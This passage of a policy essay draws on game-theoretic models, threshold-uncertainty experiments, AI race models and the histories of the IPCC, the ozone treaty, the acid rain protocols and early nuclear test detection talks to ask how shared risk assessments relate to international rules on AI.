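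Morrow's main conclusion is that the two problems interfere with each other, and that an arrangement can solve one but not both. For example, the states can settle who gets more by letting one of them lead. The leader announces a rule, and the follower adopts it because following a different rule would be worse. But the follower then has a reason to withhold its evidence, since the leader could use it to take a larger share of the gains. Countries with samples of a new virus face a similar choice about sharing them when they doubt that they will get the resulting vaccines.

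For AI, this suggests keeping the assessment of a danger somewhat separate from decisions about who bears the burden of addressing it. If a panel's finding automatically determined which AI models a country had to hold back, governments would fight over the finding, and companies would be slow to hand over data. Separating the two lets states be more honest about the evidence, but they still have to divide the burden somewhere else. Morrow's model also covers only states that want some common rule. A government that would rather have none has less reason to be honest than either player in the model.

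### Signing before anyone knows who loses

The case where A and B agree only while they do not know who the victim will be is a simple version of a result in environmental economics. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that similar countries form coalitions more easily, and that countries are more alike before scientists resolve an uncertainty than afterwards. Early negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed, and better scientific information may even make the world worse off. Economists call this helpful ignorance the "veil of uncertainty".

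Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph later found that, because of free riding, the prospect of learning could reduce the gains from an agreement even when every country faced the same unknown damage. Suppose that each of ten countries can pay 3 to act against a danger, and that each country that acts gives each of the ten a benefit of either 0.9 or 1.7, with equal odds. An agreement settles at the smallest number of members for which each member's benefit exceeds its cost, because in any larger group one member could leave and the others would still act. That number is four if the benefit is 0.9, but only two if it is 1.7. If countries wait to learn the benefit, fewer of them therefore act when action is more valuable. If they commit beforehand, based on the average benefit of 1.3, three act in either case. The total net gain then averages 30, against 26 if they wait.

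These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010) noted that work after Na and Shin's had confirmed the negative effect of learning, and examined how general it was. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's game from three countries to any number and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Fujita attributes this to a change in one assumption.

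The running example depends on two other assumptions. The first is that A can't easily pay B, since otherwise naming the victim would do no lasting harm. The second is that the rule is hard to leave, since otherwise signing early wouldn't help. Once the experts have named A, B saves 3 by leaving, so a treaty with an exit penalty below 3 would collapse when they report. The veil does little to protect a political declaration, which a government can drop with almost no penalty.

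The veil also requires that governments not know who will lose, and on AI they already know a good deal. The United States, which has most of the world's largest-scale AI computing power, knows roughly how much it would lose from a limit on that power. Governments know much less about where a loss-of-control accident would start or whom it would hurt most. If Na and Shin are right, early agreement is most likely on dangers like this, and waiting for a more precise assessment could mean missing the opportunity.

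### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

In the running example, one rule removes the danger. Many other dangers can be avoided only if everyone's combined efforts are large enough, and nobody is sure how large that is.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave in that position. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for cash in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented efforts to prevent a disaster. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

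A fair share was 15 chips, at a cost of €6. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions:

- **Everything known:** eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster.
- **Size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20:** all ten avoided it.
- **Number of chips needed uncertain, between 100 and 200:** nine groups were certain to suffer the disaster, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.
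- **Both uncertain:** seven groups were certain to suffer it, and the other three had chances of 80% to 91%.

In the second version, groups bought 155.5 chips on average. In the third they bought 77.2, well short of even the lowest possible threshold.

The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives a fair share, a player who holds back one chip saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so the buyer gets back 20 cents for €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would still gain from the purchase, but each player would rather someone else made it.

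When players knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) gives a precise limit on how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand in the same game. A €1 chip costs its buyer 95 cents, because 5 cents come back, so buying one to reduce the risk is worthwhile only if it lowers the buyer's expected loss by at least 95 cents. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives 15.8, so groups should cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips and fail if it is wider. The experiment tested five ranges with 500 students.

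| Chips needed | What one more chip saves its buyer in expected loss | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was only ten chips wider, no group escaped. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so the two papers should not count as entirely separate confirmations.

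A later experiment found a weaker effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, which let them see whether others were keeping their promises. Each player had $40. Groups that knew they had to contribute $120 in total had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240 still had a 42% chance, whereas failure was nearly certain in Magdeburg.

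Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not improve their chances of staying safe, but narrowing it to $108–$132 raised them to 61%. With ten groups in each version, that improvement could be random. Even with the narrower range, only two of the ten groups paid the full $132 that would have made them safe.

For AI, these experiments suggest that scientists would help negotiators more by locating the point at which a model becomes dangerous than by refining estimates of how many people it might kill. If estimates of that point still differ widely, each government will see little benefit in holding back one more model, and governments will probably make generous pledges and then break them.

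But the finding about the size of the loss covers only disasters that everyone knows are worth preventing. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than a player's fair share of the cost of prevention. Governments do not agree that the dangers from AI are worth the cost of preventing them. In the running example, whether a certain disaster would cost 5 or 15 makes no difference, since both are more than 3, but whether it would cost 1 or 15 matters a great deal. The players also knew the same odds, had equal amounts of money, and watched a computerised wheel settle what was uncertain.

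Governments could try to escape the problem by choosing a line themselves, such as a score on an agreed test. Everyone would then have a known number to aim at, but they still would not know where the danger begins. In the laboratory, missing a known threshold cost every player €15, whereas a government that lets a model pass the agreed score may suffer nothing. A negotiated line therefore needs its own penalty, like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, which Barrett and Dannenberg recommend as a model when fear of the threshold is not enough.

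### Knowing how close a rival is

An assessment of a frontier model shows both how capable and how dangerous the model is. If the developer's country is racing another, news of the model's capability can affect safety even if neither country learns anything new about the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning safely is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

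The danger depends on what the teams know. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2, and the maximum enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

- no chance if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each knows only its own
- 42% if each knows both

A team that knows nothing about its chances of winning has little reason to cut safety. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, any two teams close in capability cut safety, whether they are strong or weak.

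Making both teams' capabilities public is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both are public. A team that sees it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up, especially if it does not mind losing much.

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its version has two states and a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. At a decisiveness of 2, a state whose score is half a point higher wins about 73% of the time. At 6, it wins about 95% of the time. In the paper's main simulation, with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness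 of 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters more, neither state gains much by cutting corners, and the leader in a close race quickly becomes more careful.

The wartime race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could see a clear route to a weapon. Secrecy and spending grew, and the Americans later carried out the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

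Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their results to later races, but less convincingly. They attribute the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to private information, because the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four missiles to their own 40. But the states in the model all know the true odds of facing a strong rival, and the Air Force had those odds badly wrong, so the episode is better evidence of the harm false beliefs can do.

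For AI, the advice depends on the state of the race. Publishing detailed results should be fairly safe while the leader is far ahead, or while nobody knows which line of research will succeed. It is riskier when two countries are close and a small lead would decide the race. A joint testing body could reduce that risk by reporting only that a model had passed an agreed trigger and keeping the full scores confidential, though a rival would still learn something from the report.

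The winner's model may not be the only dangerous one. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's level of safety also affects the chance of disaster, and the danger rose. Each state's caution still slows only that state, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival. This version seems closer to AI, since the second-best model in the world could also help somebody build a weapon.

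Knowing who is ahead can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the UN's nuclear agency, describes a deal in which the state that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This works like A's payment to B, with technology in place of money. The two states can hardly agree on what restraint is worth until they know which of them is behind.

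### Disputes that the models assume away

In all these models, everyone agrees on how bad the disaster would be. In the running example, A and B may disagree about its probability, but both know that it would mean a loss of 10. Governments do not even agree on whether some outcomes, such as AI-written criticism of a ruling party, are bad. Two governments that disagree about that cannot fill in the same table.

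The models also treat each state as one person who responds to evidence as probability theory requires. Real experts are more stubborn. In the outbreak survey, nearly half of those who answered again kept their first estimate. Within a country, the companies that would bear most of the cost of 3 are often separate from the people who would suffer most of the harm of 10. Evidence could completely persuade a health ministry without changing the government's position.

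In the running example, A and B also keep the rule once they accept it. But if B could sign and secretly keep releasing untested models, it would save its 3 and hope that A did not notice. Both states would then need a way to check on each other, however well they agreed about the danger.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, racers cannot make agreements with each other, which is the models' most serious limitation as a guide to negotiation. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different part when states can make agreements, because each can then base its conduct on what the other does. Without a treaty, showing a close rival exactly how capable one's AI models are may lead both to cut corners on safety, but inspectors need much the same information to detect cheating if a treaty limits those models.

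## Whether science or treaty came first for climate, ozone and acid rain

Environmental treaties offer a long record for testing these models. Governments have negotiated over acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate for decades, with scientists advising them. In each case governments accepted early that a danger existed, but how much else they agreed on before writing rules varied. The ozone treaty, the most successful of these, set its first limits while scientists were still arguing about the most alarming evidence.

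### How the IPCC writes an assessment

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It is the most elaborate attempt so far to give governments a shared assessment of a danger, and people designing international panels on AI often model them on it. Volunteer scientists review the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and its 195 member governments control the start and end of the process.

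Each full assessment consists mainly of three reports, on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts, and on ways to limit it. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), each report goes through six stages:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and settle its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The panel's elected officers choose among them, aiming for a range of scientific views and for authors from both rich and poor countries.
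3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. The authors revise the draft and send it to experts and governments together. Each government returns a single set of comments.
5. Governments comment once more on a short summary for policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line.
6. Governments accept the full report as a whole.

Accepting the chapters, unlike approving the summary, involves no line-by-line discussion (IPCC 2024). By accepting them, governments say only that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Once governments have approved the summary, the authors may change the chapters only to correct minor errors or to make them consistent with it. Wording that diplomats negotiated can therefore enter the scientists' text, although the authors must list every such change in writing.

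*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the approval meeting, which lasts about five days and often runs through the last night. Staff project the summary on a screen, one passage at a time. Delegates propose changes, and authors on the podium judge whether each change fits the underlying report. When delegates are stuck, a few of them work on the passage with the authors in a side room or a corridor. The authors can usually keep out claims that the evidence does not support, but they have much less power to keep in claims that it does support, because the panel works by consensus and a determined government can hold out until the others give up the sentence.

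Governments do not take part equally. Of the 177 countries that sent anyone to the meetings Hughes counted, 104 typically sent one person, who could not attend two side meetings at once. In the most recent round of reports, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Hughes identifies roughly 30 governments as core participants, so the assessment is "shared" in the sense that these governments argue over it and the others do not block it.

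### Bargaining over sentences

UNU credits line-by-line approval with securing the political support of every participating government. A minister can hardly dismiss a finding as the work of foreign activists if the ministry's own officials approved the sentence.

But a government can distance itself from a text it has approved. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it.

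Approval also takes time and makes the summaries longer. The summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 to 53 pages during approval in 2022, and Hughes suspects some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

Governments can also make the wording more cautious. In 2007 the draft summary on physical science stated that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" (a probability above 90% in the panel's vocabulary) caused most of the observed warming. According to Hughes, China and Saudi Arabia proposed deleting "very" or qualifying the phrase. Governments eventually kept "very likely" and noted in a footnote that the treatment of remaining uncertainty was based on current methods.

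A dispute in 2014 ended differently, with governments deleting four figures and all the related paragraphs from the draft summary on limiting climate change after three days of talks in a side group. The draft had sorted countries by income to show where emissions were growing. The categories mattered because the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had required cuts only from developed countries, and governments were negotiating its successor. Many developed countries wanted the new categories, which drew attention to fast-growing emissions in places such as China. Several developing countries wanted to keep the old division and to emphasise past emissions. China complained in written comments that the draft highlighted 2000 to 2010 and neglected historical emissions per person.

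In 2007 governments were arguing about how sure the scientists were, and the authors could answer from the evidence. Evidence could not settle the 2014 dispute because it was really about who should pay. This fits James Morrow's model, in which states struggle to pool information when the same process also divides the gains.

### Climate reports and climate treaties

| IPCC assessment | What governments did next |
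|---|---|
| First, 1990 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992: a general aim, with no binding cuts |
| Second, 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997: binding cuts for developed countries |
| Third, 2001 | The United States rejects the Kyoto Protocol, 2001 |
| Fourth, 2007 | Copenhagen summit, 2009: no new treaty |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | Paris Agreement, 2015: each country sets its own target |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | First "global stocktake" of progress under the Paris Agreement, 2023 |
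| Seventh, date undecided | Second global stocktake, due in 2028 |

Each assessment came before its treaty, but governments already had a treaty in mind when they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's 1988 mandate, which Bommasani (2025) quotes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, included proposing elements for a "possible future international convention on climate". In April 1995 governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate new commitments for developed countries, several months before they approved the second assessment. The assessment still seems to have strengthened that negotiation, since the American delegation cited its findings when it came out in favour of binding targets in July 1996.

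Treaties have also influenced the science. The Kyoto Protocol let countries count some of the carbon their forests absorb, a concession governments made largely for political and economic reasons. They then asked the IPCC to assess how this could work, and its 2000 report gave them methods. Small island states later pressed to limit global warming to 1.5°C, a target few scientists had studied. The Paris Agreement included it as a goal, governments asked the IPCC for a report on it, and it became a major subject of research.

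The reports have done less to settle who should do what. A box in the 2007 assessment set out how developed and developing countries might divide the cuts. Negotiators rejected it after long discussion in Bali that year. American opposition to the Kyoto Protocol centred on the exemption of large developing countries such as China and India, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the later American withdrawal. A government could make that objection while accepting every finding in the third assessment.

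Climate is the case in which governments have worked hardest to agree on the risk first, yet after more than 30 years they still set their own targets. This is strong evidence against the idea that a shared assessment is enough to produce a strict rule. The assessments may still have been useful, since limiting climate change means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and governments might have done even less without them.

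On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. The full title of his memorandum, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), describes them as "Contrary to the Interests of the United States". The withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN received formal notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

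A country cannot resign from the IPCC, because any member of the UN may take part. It can only stop attending meetings, nominating authors and contributing money. Carbon Brief reports that the United States had already begun doing so in 2025, when it missed a full meeting of the panel for the first time since 1988. It had previously supplied about 30% of voluntary contributions. Other organisations put forward American scientists, and 55 authors of the next assessment work at American institutions.

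American experts will therefore still contribute to the reports, but as things stand the American government will not have approved any of the summaries. American officials had helped approve such summaries since 1990, under presidents of both parties. Trump was still able to withdraw, and he did not have to refute any of the findings to do so.

The remaining governments disagree about whether the next assessment should come before or after a political decision. The second global stocktake ends in late 2028, and many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more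 countries participate.

In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports, the sixth meeting in a row to end without one (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options they were considering. Under all four, the report on physical science would appear in April or May 2028. The slowest option would delay the report on impacts until April 2029 and the one on limiting climate change until July 2029. On 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again.

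The argument for a slower pace has some merit, since the panel chose its authors only in August 2025. But the reports that could come out too late for the stocktake are also the ones most relevant to money and emission cuts. Governments would have little reason to spend two years fighting over when to publish the assessments if they thought the assessments had no influence.

### The ozone treaty and the ozone hole

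In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. The reactions that destroy an ozone molecule release the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of molecules.

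The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and a few other countries took similar steps. Scientists' estimates of the eventual loss changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, when the official estimate of ozone loss was near its lowest. The convention committed them to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. They had tried to agree on limits and failed, with each side proposing a rule that would have cost it very little. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed restricting CFCs in spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community proposed capping CFC production capacity,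 when its own factories had capacity to spare.

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air currents or solar activity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They relied on models of gradual global loss, although the news probably made the subject feel more urgent.

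Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and required developed countries to halve it by 1999. That month, scientists were sending research aircraft into the ozone hole from southern Chile. They found that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose sharply exactly where ozone fell. They announced their preliminary results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

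In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were probably the main cause of the ozone hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had told American senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Within days of the panel's conclusion, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Assessments rarely change a powerful opponent's position so visibly.

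Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options.

Based on such a review, the parties can tighten the limits on any chemical already covered by the treaty. They have to try for consensus first, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In the 1987 version, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The decision binds even governments that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

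Under this arrangement, governments in 1987 had to agree only on how they would learn more and how they would change the rule, not on how severe the danger was. The clause requires governments to meet and decide with new evidence in front of them, and it prevents one reluctant government from blocking a tighter limit. Unlike a trigger, it does not oblige anyone to act on a particular finding.

The panels reported in 1989 that chlorine in the stratosphere would keep rising even if every country made the cuts agreed in Montreal. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. They also created a fund of up to $240 million over three years to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China and India had stayed out of the treaty despite unusually clear science, and joined only after the parties agreed to the fund.

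In the ozone case, some of the science came before the treaty and some came after. Governments accepted that CFCs might be dangerous, agreed on a rule, learned what was causing the ozone hole, and then made the rule much stricter. The treaty did not fund any of the aircraft flights that established the cause, so its main contribution was to give governments a quick way to act on the finding.

### Why governments signed at Montreal

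The political scientist Peter Haas gave the experts most of the credit. His 1992 article *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* describes an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy, and whom governments consult. In the ozone case, it included atmospheric scientists and officials in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and the UN Environment Programme. When politicians were unsure what to do, its members told them what the problem was and how to solve it. Members who held government posts could then turn the advice into policy.

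If Haas is right, governments should have supported strict rules earlier where such experts had more influence. The American government consulted them closely and opened the talks by proposing an eventual cut of about 95%. Britain is harder to explain, because its scientists discovered the ozone hole but its government was among the most reluctant in Europe. Haas can answer that British scientists had less access to power than American ones, but this means good science was not enough without the right officials to listen to it.

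National interests could also explain much of the American position. In 1988 the EPA estimated that following the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States would therefore have wanted the rule even if scientists had overestimated the danger tenfold. But the EPA could calculate those benefits only because scientists had estimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow, so the science and the national interest are not really separate explanations in this case.

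Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), found little support for another popular explanation, that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted governments to ban its competitors' products. The main manufacturers had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded, and they made rapid progress only after governments had committed to cuts. The experts on the treaty's technical panels, many of whom worked for companies that used CFCs, then showed one another how to do without them. The rule came first and made the alternatives cheaper and better known, which made a stricter rule acceptable.

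Parson also argues that the timing and authorship of an assessment mattered more than any particular discovery. In the 1970s, American and British official bodies had published separate assessments, and each government could cite its own. A large international assessment, completed by about 150 scientists in time for the 1986 talks, made this much harder. It showed that the leading models all predicted serious ozone losses if CFC use kept growing, although it did not settle how large those losses would be. Governments could no longer easily claim that the science supported doing nothing, but they could still disagree about what to do.

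None of this explains why the figure in the Montreal Protocol was 50%. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, argued in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992) that an epistemic community is best understood as one coalition among several. Its members have to win over or outmanoeuvre the people who can block the policy they want. Persuading governments of a danger can make possible deals that leave everyone better off, but governments still have to bargain over which one to choose.

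The record of the talks fits this account well. At first, the United States proposed a 95% cut and the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. They agreed to cut by half, although no scientific model had identified that level as safe, and within three years the parties had abandoned it as inadequate. Haas better explains why some governments came to want strict limits, while Sebenius better explains the limit they agreed on, so their theories are compatible unless one has to explain both.

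The ozone case also had advantages that other cases may lack. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and everyone was at some risk from ultraviolet light. The veil of uncertainty played little part, because governments knew when they signed roughly what a limit would cost them.

### Acid rain: a flat cut, then a computer model

In the late 1960s the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from power stations in Britain and central Europe was turning Scandinavian lakes acidic. British officials doubted it. The OECD then organised a joint measuring programme, which reported in 1977 that in several countries more than half of the sulphur that fell came from abroad.

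In November 1979 countries on both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no limits on emissions. Its timing owed much to diplomacy, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed the environment as a subject for East-West cooperation. Its main practical commitment was to support EMEP, a European monitoring network started two years earlier. EMEP combines pollution measurements with data on weather and emissions to calculate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. It had one modelling centre in Oslo and another in Moscow, so neither side had to rely entirely on the other's calculations.

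The first limit came in July 1985, when 21 governments signed a protocol in Helsinki. They promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the sulphur crossing their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The figure was the same for everyone, although a tonne of sulphur from northern England did far more harm to Norwegian lakes than a tonne from southern Italy. It was a round number that a group of willing governments had settled on the year before, and no scientist had worked out that it was the right amount. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign.

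West Germany opposed limits on the emissions that cause acid rain until 1982, when it changed sides after reports that acid rain was killing its own forests. The widespread forest death that many Germans feared never happened, but the overestimated danger helped produce the limits because it led a major polluter to see itself as a victim.

The governments that signed in Helsinki cut their combined sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993, but Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) compared countries that joined with countries that did not, and found no discernible effect of the protocol itself. Most of the governments that joined were going to cut their emissions anyway. Governments could easily agree on a flat target without a shared assessment of whose sulphur did the damage, and this may also be why the target changed so little.

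Governments signed the next sulphur protocol in Oslo in June 1994 and based it on the damage that pollution does to ecosystems. Scientists mapped "critical loads", the most pollution that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as anyone knows. Each government could submit data for its own territory. The negotiators then used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, to find the cheapest way to bring pollution closer to those levels.

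If a forest receives 30 units of sulphur a year and its critical load is 10, the gap is 20 units. Closing the whole gap everywhere in Europe was impractical, so the negotiators worked from a target of closing 60% of it, which would bring the forest down to 18 units.

Suppose that two countries pollute this forest. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs $200 in country A and $100 in country B. Each tonne from A deposits 0.3 units of sulphur on the forest, and each tonne from B deposits 0.1. Reducing the forest's sulphur by one unit therefore costs about $667 in A and $1,000 in B. The cheapest plan starts with cuts in A, even though cutting a tonne is cheaper in B. RAINS did this kind of calculation for hundreds of squares on a map of Europe at once, using EMEP's figures for where the sulphur went.

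The resulting targets differed widely. Germany promised to cut its emissions to 87% below 1980 levels by 2005 and Britain to 80% below by 2010, while Greece and Portugal had to do almost nothing. Several governments bargained for smaller cuts or later dates than those in the model's solution. The governments had also chosen the 60% target themselves, because no model could calculate how much damage they should tolerate. But they were now bargaining about departures from a common calculation, and a government that wanted a weaker target could see which neighbours would suffer.

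The acid rain agreements are the clearest example of a rule and an assessment developing together. Governments agreed that pollution crossed borders, promised to measure it, adopted a crude rule, and then used the measurements to write a more precise one.

### Why negotiators trusted the acid rain model

*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, compares assessments that influenced policy with others that governments ignored. It concludes that an assessment has influence when the people who are meant to use it think that it has three qualities:

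- salience, meaning that it helps with a decision they actually face
- credibility, meaning that its claims are probably true
- legitimacy, meaning that the process was fair and took their concerns into account

Different audiences can judge the same document differently. In 1990 the Brazilian delegation brought its own study to an IPCC meeting because it disputed the draft's account of how much tropical deforestation contributed to climate change. Most of the panel's authors came from rich countries, so even if their science was sound, a Brazilian official had reason to wonder whether they had looked as hard at other sources of emissions.

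RAINS did well on all three. It gave negotiators the figures they needed for each country, and it relied on measurements that governments had been checking for more than a decade. The institute that built it had both Soviet and American founding members, and governments had supplied much of the data. An AI equivalent would be much harder to build, because nobody can trace harm in one country to models from another as precisely as EMEP traced sulphur.

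Improving one quality can damage another. Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's summaries more legitimate to governments but also longer and slower to produce, and a report published after the global stocktake will be of little use to the people conducting it. Authors can protect credibility by rejecting unsupported wording, but they cannot restore a figure that governments have deleted.

Researchers can't explain why governments acted on an assessment by calling it credible and legitimate if their only evidence for those qualities is that governments acted on it. They need evidence from before the decision, such as governments with opposed interests using the same figures in their own proposals. The acid rain negotiators did this, so acid rain is one of the better-supported cases.

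Even so, the model only partly explains the 1994 agreement. Britain, which had rejected a 30% cut in 1985, accepted one of 80%. By then the British government had privatised the electricity industry, and the new companies were replacing coal with natural gas, which contains very little sulphur. British emissions were going to fall steeply even without a protocol. RAINS probably had more influence on how governments divided the cuts than on whether Britain was willing to make them.

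## How experts agreed on nuclear test detection before diplomats agreed on a ban

Governments negotiating a ban on nuclear tests asked scientists whether a country could break the ban undetected, whereas the acid rain negotiators used scientific measurements to work out how far each country should cut its pollution. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva took seven weeks to answer the detection question, and new data undermined their answer within five months. In 1976 another group of experts began designing and testing a monitoring system, and much of the design went into a treaty twenty years later.

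### Why the experts met in 1958

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Scientists disagreed about the wider danger. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric tests continued. Edward Teller, who wanted to keep developing weapons, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

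The American government wanted a control system before it signed a ban, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet government wanted the ban first, because it feared that foreign inspectors would spy. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that experts from both sides begin by working out how to detect tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed to the proposal in May.

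Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the two governments expected different things from the meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was on its way and the experts would fill in the details. American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

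### Why a small explosion looks like an earthquake

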